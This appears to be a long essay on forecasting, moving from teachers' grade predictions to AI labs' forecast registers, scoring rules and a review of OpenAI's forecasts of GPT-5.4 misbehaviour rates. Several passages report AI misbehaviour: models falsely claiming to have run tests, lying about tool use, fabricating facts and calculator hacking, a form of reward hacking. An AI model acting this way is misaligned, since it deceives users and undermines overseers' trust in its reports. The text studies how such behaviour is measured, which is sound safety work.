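Park, Gabriele and Joram (2016), in *Elementary mathematics teachers' judgment accuracy and calibration accuracy*, asked whether better forecasting goes with better teaching. In their study, 39 teachers predicted how 150 pupils would do on easy and difficult multiplication and division problems, and rated their confidence in each prediction. The researchers compared these forecasts with the end-of-year maths results of all 834 pupils in the teachers' classes. Teachers whose confidence matched their accuracy had pupils with higher results, but teachers' accuracy alone did not predict the results.

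One plausible explanation is that a teacher who knows which judgments are shaky will check them before choosing the next lesson. Without that knowledge, a teacher may fail to act on a correct judgment or may confidently act on a wrong one. However, a 2018 study by Thiede and colleagues found a positive relationship between accuracy and achievement, so the evidence on accuracy is mixed. Both findings are also correlations, and good teachers may be better both at teaching and at recognizing which of their judgments are uncertain.

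### Pupils' estimates of their own grades

Pupils forecasting their own results have different information from teachers. They know how much they studied and how the exam felt, but usually not how the rest of the class did. In *Reflection on exam grades to improve calibration of secondary school students*, Nederhand, Tabbers and colleagues (2020) spent a year following 219 pupils in nine classes at one Dutch school, all taught by the same French teacher. At the end of each French exam, pupils estimated their grade on a scale from 1 to 10, and they got their actual grade about a week later.

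Pupils in three classes then received only their grades. In another three, they also calculated the difference between their estimate and their grade. In the remaining three, they calculated the difference, noted what they had based the estimate on and, if they had missed by at least half a point, explained why. This last exercise resembles a small forecast review.

The pupils' estimates improved about equally in all three groups. At the start they were off by about one grade point, and the error shrank by roughly 0.03 points per exam, or 0.15 points over six exams. Nederhand and colleagues call this better calibration, though they measured the distance between estimate and grade, not the accuracy of the pupils' confidence. The added reflection did not improve accuracy further. Confidence grew in the reflection classes, but pupils there had started out less confident than the others.

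All the pupils made estimates, so there is some doubt about whether estimating caused the improvement in French. For comparison, the same pupils estimated their German and maths grades only at the beginning and end of the period, and their accuracy in those subjects did not improve significantly. But the average miss in German fell from 1.15 to 1.03, nearly as much as in French. Some of the progress may therefore have come from pupils growing older or getting used to the exams.

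The pupils also made their estimates after seeing the exam questions, which is easier than forecasting. Foster and colleagues had university students predict their results before each of 13 exams, with feedback each time, and their predictions did not become more accurate. In the reflection exercise, a quarter of the pupils who should have explained an inaccurate estimate wrote nothing, and some of the others only restated the error, as in "I rated myself too low". A more demanding exercise might have worked better.

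### When a forecast serves another purpose

All of these researchers wanted honest best guesses, and the people making them had little reason to give anything else. British teachers who predict grades for university applications are under different pressures. *Minority report* (Murphy and Wyness, 2020) covers three years of applications and reports that 16% of applicants had accurate predictions and 75% had predictions that were too high, which leaves about 9% whose predictions were too low. If teachers were giving their best guesses, the errors would probably be much more evenly balanced.

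Teachers have good reasons to predict high grades. An optimistic prediction may win a pupil an offer, and a pessimistic one may lose the pupil a place. UCAS, the service that handles university applications, encourages optimistic predictions to inspire pupils. The same grade therefore serves as a forecast, a recommendation and a source of motivation. A teacher who predicts what a pupil might achieve on a good day is doing what the system encourages, but anyone who reads that grade as the most likely result will usually find it too high.

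An overall average would hide how prediction errors differ between groups of applicants. *Predicted grades* (Wyness, 2016), an earlier report covering nearly 1.4 million students, also found that only 16% of results matched the predictions. According to Times Higher Education's *Report urges change to UK’s ‘inaccurate’ predicted grades system*, disadvantaged students were more likely than others to receive predictions that were too high, but among students with high grades, the disadvantaged ones were more likely to receive predictions that were too low.

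Corver argues in *Predicted grades and university admissions* that the usual criticism of teachers' predictions, that they are inaccurate and unfair, is very likely wrong on both counts. If top grades are rarer in one group of pupils, even an unprejudiced forecaster will expect them less often there, and will therefore underestimate more of the pupils in that group who do get them. This would explain the apparent unfairness without any bias by teachers, but it would not help a pupil who had missed out on a place.

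Schools also collect forecasts for their own managers. Many schools in England have had regular "data drops", deadlines by which teachers enter a grade for every pupil, and "flight paths", which chart a pupil's expected progress from earlier test results to a later grade. The Teacher Workload Advisory Group's *Making data work* (2018) examined these practices for the government, including predictions and targets for individual pupils. In a Department for Education news story, the group's chair, Becky Allen, described "widespread data practices that don't help pupil progress" but add to teachers' workload.

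According to the teachers' union NASUWT, the group thought it unfair to hold teachers to account for pupils' progress along flight paths, which is largely outside teachers' control. It advised schools to hold data drops no more than two or three times a year, if at all. Using a flight path also confuses a target with a forecast. If a teacher expects a pupil to fall behind, and managers treat falling behind as the teacher's failure, the safest grade to enter is the one on the path. The school then loses the early warning that the data was meant to provide. The group was investigating workload, though, so its report is better evidence of wasted effort than of dishonest forecasts.

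The practice was hard to stop. The Department for Education (2018) states that the government accepted all the recommendations in full, but Schools Week reported that the department had stopped short of telling academy trusts, which run groups of state schools, not to demand attainment updates from all their schools. The following year the education secretary was still asking for help to end the collection of unnecessary data for audits, in a letter published as the Department for Education's *Data burdens on schools*.

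### Lessons that could carry over to labs

Applying these findings about teachers to AI labs is an inference. The main obstacle is that labs have fewer outcomes to compare with their forecasts and wait longer for them. A teacher gets about 30 results from one test, while a lab may need months to find out how people misuse a single model.

The best-supported lesson is to improve the evidence that forecasters use. A lab could record what each forecast was based on, such as a benchmark score or an expert tester's impression, and later check which kinds of evidence had predicted the outcome. This would take many releases, because with five, the correlation between a test score and a later outcome would have to exceed about 0.88 to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. OpenAI's simulation method produces more forecasts per model, but they all depend on the same simulator and may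 be wrong for the same reason.

Staff could get more practice by forecasting results that arrive quickly, such as tomorrow's score on a safety test. This takes little effort, and the evidence from the Dutch pupils gives some reason to think it might help. It is less clear that the skill would transfer, because someone who becomes good at predicting benchmark scores may be no better at predicting what criminals will do with the model.

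The pupils' results also suggest that a lab shouldn't make staff write an explanation for every small miss. They are weak evidence against investigating important misses, because a pupil filling in a form about a French exam can only guess at the cause of a miss, while Williams and colleagues could trace their errors by experiment.

Recording forecasters' confidence seems worthwhile even before it improves their accuracy, because managers could order more tests where forecasters are unsure. If a lab records confidence as probabilities, it can also check them with a scoring rule.

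Finally, a lab could keep its forecasts separate from its targets and its arguments for releasing a model. An engineer might aim to halve a type of misbehaviour by the next release but expect to cut it by only a tenth, and the forecast register should contain the expected cut. The limit of two or three collections a year would be a poor rule for labs to copy, because it reflects how long teachers spend entering grades. A lab can automate much of the collection, but somebody still has to use the results.

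## Writing forecasts that can later be judged

The claim that "the next model will be much better at hacking" is almost impossible to check. If the model turns out somewhat better, the people who made the claim and those who doubted it can both say they were right. A forecast register prevents this argument by requiring forecasters to settle the details in advance. The table shows how the claim might look as an entry in a fictional lab's register.

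| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the release version of our next flagship model solve at least half of the 40 challenges in version 3 of our private hacking test? (Each challenge took experts about eight hours.) |
| Probability | 35% |
| Dates | Forecast made on 11 January 2027, to be settled by 30 June 2027 |
| Resolution rule | The first full run counts, with one attempt per challenge and the same tools and computing budget as on 11 January. The judge removes broken challenges from the total. If no release version exists by 30 June, the forecast is void. |
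| Information used | Scores of the last three models on version 3 (4, 7 and 12 out of 40) and the training plan of 8 January |
| Reasons | Scores have grown by about 70% per model, which points to about 20. But the hardest challenges need skills that no model has shown yet. |
| Dissent | One security researcher gives 60%, because the new training includes many more long tasks. |
| Decision | At 25% or more, we build identity checks for users of the hacking features before release. |
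| Owner | Head of cyber evaluations |
| Judge | An engineer on another team with no stake in the release date |

In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for company safety policies, a model reaches a danger level for hacking when it can succeed half the time on challenges that take a typical expert eight hours.

The information and the reasons matter most when a forecast fails, because they let reviewers see whether the forecaster had the wrong facts or drew a bad conclusion from the right ones. Dissent belongs in the register because an average would hide it. If the testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off had recorded a probability that OpenAI would have to withdraw it, the company could have compared that probability with the testers' forecasts for other launches.

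The decision field shows which errors matter. In the example, raising the forecast from 35% to 45% would not change the decision, but lowering it from 30% to 20% would lead to the identity checks being cancelled. A forecast that could not affect any decision may not be worth making, except as practice.

The judge should test the resolution rule before anyone relies on it, for example by having two people apply it to the previous model's results and checking whether they reach the same verdict. Forecasters who change their minds should add a new dated entry and leave the old one unchanged. Otherwise the register will contain only the last forecast before each result, which is usually the easiest one to get right.

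### Rewriting claims about misuse and alignment

"Criminals may use the model for fraud" cannot turn out wrong, because it is compatible with any amount of fraud, including none. The register could instead include a forecast of how many of 200,000 randomly chosen conversations from the first 90 days after release will contain help with fraud. This is better than forecasting how many accounts the lab will ban for fraud, because that number also rises when the lab hires more investigators. The resolution rule would include a written definition of fraud and the version of the automated filter that picks out suspicious conversations, and would count a case only if two reviewers agreed on it.

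The forecaster might give a median of 30 cases and an 80% range from 12 to 70, with a 10% chance on each side. The range must be wide partly because of chance variation in the sampling. Even a forecaster who knew that such samples average 30 cases would see between 23 and 37 only about 83% of the time. The count leaves out any fraud that the filter misses, and a lab that lets people download its model would not see most of the misuse.

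"We have no evidence that the model is deceptive" is a claim about past tests, and it would be true even if nobody had looked. For a coding assistant, a forecaster could make a narrower claim that the lab can check against its logs, such as a 90% chance that the model will report passing tests it never ran in fewer than 20 of 10,000 randomly chosen coding sessions. The forecaster should also specify how to count unclear cases, such as a session in which the model ran half of the tests. One false report does not prove deception in general, but a lab can make many forecasts like this, as OpenAI did when it forecast the rates of 20 behaviours. The lab also needs a forecast for surprises, such as the chance that within 90 days staff will find a serious kind of misbehaviour that is missing from their list.

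### Finding forecasts hidden in release decisions

Many of a lab's most important forecasts are implicit in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use, or in a decision about what to test and build. To find them, a reviewer can go through the argument for release and ask what later event would show each claim to be false. The claims below resemble ones in METR's template. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden question.

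| Claim in support of release | A forecast hidden in it |
|---|---|
| Testers spent thousands of hours and found no universal jailbreak. | Nobody outside the company will demonstrate one within six months. |
| The new model is at least as safe as the current one. | No misbehaviour on our list will be more common in real use than it is now. |
| The model will not sabotage our work. | Auditors will find no sabotage in 1,000 randomly chosen changes that the model made to our code. |
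| Identity checks keep criminals away from the hacking features. | We will ban fewer than 1% of verified accounts for hacking in the first year. |

Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI already have to do part of this work. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on severe risks, requires a company's report on a new model to list the foreseeable conditions under which the company's reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. If the company releases the model, somebody there presumably thinks each condition is unlikely to arise soon. That judgment is a forecast, and the register should record the probability and the period it covers.

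Some decisions rest on forecasts that nobody stated. OpenAI's cap on the length of GPT-3's output made sense only if misuse would mostly involve long texts, and managers who skip a test to save time are assuming that it would have found nothing important. Reviewers should look for these forecasts before the release, write them down, and ask the people who made the decision whether the wording is fair. After a failure, reviewers could too easily attribute to them a foolish forecast that they never made.

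### When the facts change after the forecast

Outside forecasters have published several checks of their own predictions, and most of the problems they ran into could also occur inside a lab. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress during 2025. The median forecasts for technical tests were mostly accurate. They were almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems (40% against an actual 40.7%), and about 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. The main exception was Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, where the median forecast was 62% and the best model scored 82%.

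Epoch AI suspects that some forecasters ignored the trend in Cybench scores and that others expected companies to keep high hacking scores quiet. The second group was predicting both how good the models would get and whether anybody would publish the results. A lab should record these as separate forecasts.

The recorded score for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its analysis. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled the miss from 6.3 points to 12.6. Epoch AI had called the forecast "fairly close", which fits the original score better than the corrected one. A resolution rule should specify the source of the result and a date on which the judge will check for corrections and close the question.

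Another question became void when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risk categories in April 2025. The median forecaster had given a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating for the risk of its models persuading people from medium to high. A company's own rating is convenient to predict, but the company can redefine or abolish it. The company may also raise a rating without being sure that its model has the capability. METR's template, for example, mentions three developers that took precautions because their models *might* have reached a biological danger level. Naming a fallback measure in the resolution rule, such as a particular test, would help with both problems.

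The survey's revenue question had an outdated starting point. It gave the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as $4.7 billion, based on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but by the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, or 3.4 times the figure in the survey, and the actual total was $30.4 billion. If forecasters arrived at their answers by multiplying the figure they were given, the same multiple applied to the newer figure would have produced about $22 billion, so the old figure may explain about 40% of the miss. A reviewer who did not know what information the forecasters had would attribute the whole miss to their judgment.

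### When people disagree about what the forecast was

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's account of 2025 with events and estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario was much more specific than most predictions about AI, but there was still plenty of room to disagree about how accurate it had been.

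One of its measures was the length of coding tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as predicted by a typical path from the forecasters' mathematical model, but 0.66 times as fast as predicted by the graph they originally shared, which contained an error. Someone who relied on the graph could reasonably say progress was a third slower than predicted, while the forecasters could reasonably say it was on schedule.

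The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging by category gives between 58% and 66%, while the 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, and the AI Futures Project preferred to average by category so that this subject would not dominate. That is a sensible reason, but a lab that chooses its method in advance won't have to defend the choice after learning which method makes the forecast look better.

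The scenario's wording also confused readers. It predicted that companies would "frequently" update their models by late 2025. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog took this to mean retraining every day or week and marked the prediction down. An author replied that the scenario had placed continual learning in early 2027. Other readers asked when the fictional model Agent-1 was supposed to appear and how capable it would be, because the text and a widely shared graph seemed to give different dates.

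The authors had tried to prevent one such argument. They predicted that real use in 2025 would bring no incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die, and a footnote excluded behaviour that a user had deliberately prompted. Then xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly in response to users and partly unprompted, and they could not say how much this should count. Nobody can write a rule for every borderline case, so the register should also give the judge authority to decide them.

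### When a test stands in for the real danger

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study with a much clearer question. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems with laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

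The miss was embarrassing, but the question was good because it named both a test and a group of people to beat. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8% on the test, while virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. An AI could therefore pass the typical expert well before it matched the best team, so if the question had asked only about "expert-level virology", a forecaster could have chosen whichever date looked better.

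The test result did not settle whether AI could help an amateur make a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a more realistic trial in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. About half, chosen at random, could use AI models as well as the internet. The median forecaster expected 27% of the people with AI to complete all three tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without AI.

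So forecasters underestimated AI on the question-and-answer test and overestimated its usefulness in the laboratory. A company that had registered only one of these forecasts would have concluded that its staff worried too little or too much, depending on which one it registered. When a test is used as a proxy for a real danger, the register needs a forecast for the test result and another for the danger itself.

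### When the benchmark changes

Even a well-chosen test may stop being useful before the forecast is due. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% and by 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Later models scored so similarly that the test could barely distinguish them. Once a test reaches this point, researchers bring out a harder version, and a forecast about the old one may have no result, or a result on a different scale.

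Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence behind AI forecasts up to August 2026, covering 62 AI systems. One part of the audit concerns METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. METR updated the measure from version 1.0 to version 1.1, and seven systems had results on both. If the update had lengthened or shortened every horizon by the same proportion, growth would look the same on either version. Costa estimated this relationship instead:

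log₂(new horizon) = constant + 1.206 × log₂(old horizon)

A doubling on version 1.0 therefore becomes growth by a factor of 2^1.206, or about 2.3, on version 1.1. Eightfold growth becomes about twelvefold, so a forecast of "more than tenfold growth" would be wrong on version 1.0 and right on version 1.1. Seven systems are also too few for a reliable conversion. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 1.021 to 1.390, so eightfold growth on version 1.0 could become anything from about 8.4-fold to 18-fold on version 1.1. Costa calculates that detecting a slope 10% away from 1 with reasonable confidence would take about 31 systems.

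A lab can avoid most of this by keeping the old test, with its tools and grading method, and running the new model on both the old and new versions. If that is impossible, the resolution rule should name the replacement test and explain how to convert scores. The rule should also identify the exact model. Meta once entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick on a public leaderboard, and according to Sarma and colleagues, it differed substantially from the public version.

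Costa also found that only seven of the 62 systems had both a public estimate of the computing power used in training and a METR time horizon, which is very little data for predicting one from the other. Of 71 measurements, 52 came from a single METR programme. These share tasks and methods, so they may share errors, and they provide less evidence than 52 independent results would. The audit covers a selected sample of public evidence, and labs know how much computing power they used. But a lab where one team builds all the tests could have the same problem with shared errors. Costa recommends that forecasters set out in advance how they will test their method on past data, which is easy to leave out of a register.

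### What codes and company frameworks require

The EU code requires its signatories to make some forecasts. Each company must define levels of danger, called systemic risk tiers, for its models and estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier it has already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It must also estimate the probability and severity of each serious risk, although a word such as "moderate" is enough. The code only suggests forecasting general trends, such as growth in computing power, as one of several ways to gather information.

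The code includes some elements of a forecast review. After a release, signatories must use their best efforts to collect information that bears on the estimated dates. They must also allow a safety margin for uncertainty, and the code mentions the past accuracy of similar assessments as one thing to consider. They must reassess their frameworks at least once a year, and any update needs a version number and an explanation, so old estimates should at least remain on record. But the measures on dates, risk estimates and safety margins do not require anyone to score old forecasts against what happened, so a company could give a new range of dates every year and never compare it with the last one.

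Signatories have to include the estimated dates in their own frameworks, and METR's template has wording for this. It has blanks for the probability of passing the current tier within a given number of months, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and the justification, assumptions and uncertainties. That is more precise than the code requires. This part of the template has no blanks for dissent, a judge or the decision that depends on the date, so a lab would have to add them.

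Companies outside the code can set and change their own rules. OpenAI's 2023 framework, which Epoch AI quotes, described how the company would "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks. OpenAI later removed the framework's persuasion category.

Signatories may eventually pool their forecasts. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce has discussed combining companies' estimates into an industry view. Pooling could produce better dates, but readers cannot judge any one company's forecasters from a combined estimate, so each company should record its own estimate first.

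### When a forecast changes the outcome

Suppose forecasters expect 60 cases of fraud in the sample of conversations described earlier, so managers add a filter, and reviewers find only 15. The forecast looks wrong, but it may be why there were so few cases. A forecast can also help make itself true. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law, an observation about progress in computer chips that the industry turned into a shared plan.

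A conditional question deals with this by including the safeguard in the forecast. The forecaster gives one number for a release with the current filter and another for a release with the new one. The judge scores the number that matches what the lab did and voids the other. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study answered conditional questions about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if there were also protections against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. A government can see from the difference how much the experts think these measures would help.

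Conditional forecasts are easy to misread, however. If managers add the filter only when early signs look bad, releases with the filter may well have more fraud than releases without it. An accurate forecaster would then give the higher number to the release with the filter, and a careless reader would conclude that filters cause fraud. The forecast for the option not chosen is void, so it also remains untested. Where the stakes are low, a lab can solve both problems by applying the new filter to a random half of accounts, so that the judge can score both numbers. Leaving half of accounts without a filter for biological weapons would be reckless, so there the lab will have to rely on tests before release.

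A lab can also check whether forecasters update when a condition comes true. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the yearly epidemic risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best virology team. AI then matched it. Yet when Parry and colleagues later asked about a similar catastrophe in 2028, the median forecast was still 0.3%, even before participants saw the disappointing laboratory results. The two surveys had different samples and slightly different definitions, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, but a lab can avoid the sampling problem by asking the same people both times. When a condition in the register comes true, the forecast's owner should either adopt the number recorded for that case or write down why they chose another.

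## Scoring forecasts against what happened

After the judge has settled a forecast, the lab can score it. The lab can learn little from one score, but it can use the average of many to tell whether a forecaster or method is any good, and whether it improves from one release to the next.

### Two scoring rules

Forecasters usually use the Brier score for yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave an event a 10% chance scores (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 if it happens, while someone who gave it 40% scores 0.36. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

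The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is the natural logarithm of that probability with the minus sign removed, so lower scores are again better.

| Forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log score if the event happens | Log score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
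| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.998 | almost 0 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.99998 | almost 0 | 11.51 | almost 0 |

The two rules differ most on rare events. In the last two rows, one forecast is a hundredth of the other. When the event happens, their Brier scores are almost identical but their log scores are far apart, which makes the log score more suitable for rare misbehaviour. But a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad log score, and their average stays infinitely bad however well they forecast later. A lab that uses the log score should forbid forecasts of 0% and 100%.

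Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance expects a Brier score of 0.21 if they forecast 30%, and 0.25 if they forecast 10% or 50%. Using the absolute gap between forecast and outcome as the score would reward exaggeration, because the same forecaster would expect a gap of 0.42 with a forecast of 30% but only 0.30 with a forecast of 0%.

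A good score may mean the questions were easy. If some kind of incident follows one release in ten, a forecaster who always says 10% will average a Brier score of 0.09 without knowing anything about any particular model. The lab therefore needs a baseline forecast, a simple prediction that a real forecast should beat. For the rate of a known misbehaviour, an obvious baseline is the previous model's rate.

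### Bad luck or a bad forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives ten independent events a 10% chance each. If the forecasts are right, at least one event will happen about 65% of the time, two or more about 26%, three or more about 7%, and four or more about 1.3%. Three surprises are a good reason to examine the forecaster's method, particularly since three or more would happen about 62% of the time if the true chances were 30%, but they don't prove the forecasts were wrong. In a lab where 14 teams each made ten such forecasts, about one team would have three or more surprises by luck. Reviewers who looked only at that team would probably find something wrong with its method, because every method has faults.

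All of this assumes that the events are independent, but events forecast for the same model rarely are. The same training run produced all of the model's behaviours, the same people use it, and forecasters often rely on the same tests. For example, a training flaw might have a 10% chance of occurring and raise the chance of each of the ten events from 5% to 55%. The overall chance of each event would still be 10%, but five or more surprises would happen in about 1 in 14 sets of ten events, compared with about 1 in 600 if the events were independent.

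The errors in OpenAI's simulation forecasts seem to be related. In a retrospective test on GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues forecast that the rates of banned content would fall in all nine categories that they compared with older tests. The rates fell in six. For GPT-5.4, their forecasts were too low in eight of 11 content categories. Neither pattern proves that the errors had a common cause, but it would be unwise to treat the forecasts in either group as independent evidence.

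Errors in forecasts about the same model may also have a more general common cause. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) compared two ways of ranking AI models by how well they behave, one using ordinary conversations and the other using artificial scenarios meant to provoke serious misconduct. For the 11 models with both rankings, the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. Both methods may measure a "shared general safety-quality factor", although Sheahan and Carroll are unsure. If such a factor exists, a lab that overestimates it for a model will make many wrong forecasts at once. A record covering several releases is therefore more informative than the same number of forecasts about one.

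### How OpenAI checked its forecasts

Williams and colleagues show how a lab can score forecasts. They had GPT-5.4 write new replies in past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2, then had GPT-5 Thinking grade the replies in 20 categories. Eleven categories concerned content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing search results or claiming to be working in the background.

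After the release, the researchers ran the same graders on about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 from two weeks in March 2026. The sample left out business customers, outside developers, OpenAI's coding agent and any conversation with an attached file, so the scores apply only to fairly ordinary use of ChatGPT. Using the same graders both times makes the comparison fair but hides some errors. If a grader misses half of all lies, it will miss half in both the simulation and real use, and the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high as the measured one.

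Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with the previous model's real rate and with forecasts based on what OpenAI calls Challenging Prompts, difficult real requests on which earlier models had misbehaved. These tests cover only nine of the categories, and OpenAI was still using them for launch decisions in June 2026. To turn test results into forecasts, the researchers fitted a separate line for each category to the test results and real rates of three earlier models, which are very few points for fitting a line. For example, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the tests of non-violent wrongdoing, so the forecast was 0.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 11.4.

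The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, but anyone who had used GPT-5.4 since its release could have formed an impression of its behavior.

They then found two mistakes in the comparison. One was an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts, and fixing it made those forecasts better. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 turns instead of 267.7, which made the previous-rate baseline look much worse than it was. To their credit, they published the results from every stage:

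| Forecasts and analysis | Simulation against the previous model's rates | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered on 6 March, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Registered on 20 April, after the method changed | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Corrected after the researchers saw the results | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

Each p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if it were no better than the alternative. To calculate it, the researchers took the difference between the two methods' log scores in each category, then averaged the differences under every possible combination of reversed signs, about a million for 20 categories. In the comparison with previous rates, 66% of these averages were at least as favourable to the simulation as the actual average, so there is no evidence that the simulation beat the previous rates overall.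 The result against Challenging Prompts is better, but it became final only after the researchers had seen the outcomes, and they say it does not confirm their hypothesis.

### What the simulation got right

The simulation did best at forecasting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across three releases, 13 of the rates that could be compared with Challenging Prompts changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of them and Challenging Prompts for seven, which is close to chance. Nine of the 13 come from retrospective tests on earlier models. The other four come from GPT-5.4, where the simulation was right about all four and Challenging Prompts about two.

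The gap of five cases came from only two categories. Three were in extremism, where the tests had found no unsafe replies from any model and so could not forecast a change, and two were in violent wrongdoing. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the tests in 16, a smaller lead.

Before a release, managers also cannot know which rates will change a lot, only which changes the simulation forecasts. Going by the rounded rates in the paper, the simulation forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases, and the direction was right in ten of those 12. That is still a good record, and this measure is closer to what someone deciding on a release needs to know.

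The direction of a change is easier to forecast than the rate itself because some errors cancel out when two simulated rates are compared. The rate of hateful content in the simulation rose from 14.3 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 to 25.1 for GPT-5.4, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. Both simulated rates were too low, but they correctly showed an increase.

### Why it did not beat the previous rates

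The simulation predicted rates more accurately than a forecast of no change from the previous model in 11 of 20 categories. It did better in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues suggest this is because many behaviours barely changed between the two models, and the simulation has a built-in bias that matters most when little else is changing. That's plausible, but the result in the first group is partly due to how the categories were selected, since a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in categories chosen because they changed.

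Other figures make the simulation look stronger. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times, so a typical forecast for a behaviour with a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, across three releases. Pooling common and rare behaviours inflates this correlation, just as pooling strong and weak classes inflates the correlation for teachers. Most of it comes from knowing that fabricated facts are common and extremism is rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

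The overall result also depends heavily on a few categories. For lying about tools, the simulation forecast 198 cases per 100,000 turns, which was far closer to the real rate of 207 than the previous rate of 65 was. For fabricated facts, it forecast 127 when the real rate was 322, and the previous rate of 268 was far closer. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average.

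This is partly due to the choice of scoring rule. For a behaviour that occurs K times in N turns, the log score of a forecast rate p is:

−[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)]

The paper divides this by N to get a score per turn. Common behaviours still have more influence on the score, because there are more cases in which the forecast can be wrong. The forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5, and it worsened the simulation's score more than a forecast for another behaviour that was too low by a factor of 21. If a lab cares equally about rare and common behaviours, it should look at the factor by which each forecast missed as well as the log score. If it wants to give some behaviours more weight because they do more harm, it should set the weights before it sees the results.

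### Splitting up the largest error

The forecast for calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, missed by a factor of 21. This behavior may lead a user to believe that the model looked something up when it only did a calculation. OpenAI considers it a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what the score was meant to encourage.

GPT-5.2 showed the behavior 11.0 times per 100,000 turns. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall by about 85%, to 1.7, for GPT-5.4, but it more than tripled to 35.2. In a sample of 100,000 turns with 35 cases, the log score summed over all turns (lower is better) would be about 386 for the simulation's forecast and 330 for a forecast that reused GPT-5.2's rate. A perfect forecast would score about 314, so these scores are useful only for comparison.

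Chance explains little of the gap between the forecast and the observed rate. The researchers had about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2, so a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 probably came from about three cases. With so few cases, the true rate in the simulation could have been as high as about 4.4 per 100,000. The observed rate was still at least eight times higher than that, leaving reviewers to explain the rest.

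The forecast could be wrong because the simulated environment differed from the real one, or because people talked to GPT-5.4 about different things than they had to GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues could measure both errors once GPT-5.4 had redone its own conversations in the simulation. The difference between the resulting rate and the real rate gives the error from the environment, since the conversations are the same. The difference between the resulting rate and the original forecast gives the error from changed conversations, since the model and the environment are the same.

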